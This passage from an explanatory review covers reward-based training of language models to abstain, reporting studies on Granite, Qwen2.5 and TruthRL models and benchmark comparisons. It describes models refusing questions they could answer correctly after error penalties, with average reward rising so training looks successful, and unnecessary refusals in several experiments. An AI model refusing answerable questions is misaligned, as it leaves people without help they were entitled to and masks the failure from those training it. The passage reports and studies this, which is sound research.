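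The test had only about 100 questions, so even a ten-point difference could be due to chance. Granite's collapse is too large to dismiss as chance, and it shows that a higher abstention rate doesn't prove better judgment.

The same method failed in a different way on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had few abstentions to strengthen. With a reward of −0.25, the model got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then first fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. A model may therefore keep answering after its reward changes because it has had too little practice at abstaining, not because it can't tell when it is uncertain.

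### Rewards combined with unanswerable questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang trained a 3B version of Qwen2.5 to abstain and explain what information was missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The model received 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. It lost 1 point for abstaining on an answerable question.

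On answerable test questions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.4%, and unnecessary refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. The model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%.

When the researchers left out the unanswerable training questions, accuracy reached 67.5%, but the model refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions. This supports the idea that models stop abstaining because they never practise it. Without the penalty for unnecessary refusals, the model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions and its accuracy dropped to 46.1%.

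The reward produced only part of the improvement, however, because the model already refused 51.9% of the unanswerable questions after fine-tuning alone. The main test also came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples. On each of two other tests, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by about 10 points.

Rewarding the reasoning process can also improve abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether necessary information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so this experiment also combines practice at abstaining with a new reward. The results still suggest that much of the additional reasoning was unnecessary for deciding when to abstain.

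### When a penalty silences a model

A penalty for errors can make a model stop answering questions it can answer correctly, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the training questions, the easy ones, and a 20% chance on the other half, the hard ones. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −4.5 and an abstention 0. Answering an easy question then scores 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one scores −3.4.

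The ideal model answers only the easy questions. During training, however, the losses on hard questions may reduce a general willingness to answer that affects the easy questions too. If a is the probability of answering, the pressure to change that willingness is proportional to

a(1 − a) × (average score for answering − pull towards the original model)

As a approaches zero, so does the factor a(1 − a), and the reward for answering easy questions and the term that normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour therefore both lose almost all their effect. The average reward rises from negative to nearly zero, which makes training appear to be working even though the model is ceasing to answer.

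Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 questions the model could answer, the median probability that it would try fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7B model also stopped answering, but it recovered on most of the questions after more than 6,000 steps.

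The *TruthRL* models did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that these models lost only 1 point for a wrong answer, and suggest that the models' training data may have been easy enough to make answering everything a good strategy. This explanation fits the tests with documents better than the tests without them, where even the models trained to answer everything were usually wrong. The collapse experiments also used a fixed choice between answering and refusing at the start of a response, which may behave differently from a refusal in free text.

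As a remedy, Che and colleagues trained the model to answer every question and trained a separate estimate of its confidence. After training, they used a confidence threshold to decide which answers to withhold. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%. This method separates the model's confidence in an answer from the decision to give it, while a single abstention rate combines the two.

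### Differences between developers

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered between 36% and 39% of the questions correctly, but Claude gave wrong answers to 31%, while the other two gave wrong answers to more than 50%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot explain how often a model gives a false answer. Decisions about training or deployment probably matter, but we cannot tell which ones from the scores.

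Different training methods can produce similar error rates, so the error rate alone may not show which method a developer used. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in 256 attempts. When tested without documents, this model answered 11% of the questions wrong and 10% right. A version trained with reinforcement learning that distinguished abstentions from errors answered 13% wrong and 19% right.

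Conversely, the same reward can produce very different models. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions and Qwen on 16%. A large gap between two companies' models therefore doesn't prove that only one company penalised errors. The gap could also come from what the base models knew, how often they abstained before reinforcement learning, or how well they followed the test's instruction to admit ignorance.

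Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences, but not all. GLM-4.6 and GLM-5 had nearly the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience but very different abstention rates, and Z AI may have changed the base model, the fine-tuning data and the rewards at once. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and test each copy twice, first requiring it to answer every question and then allowing it to abstain.
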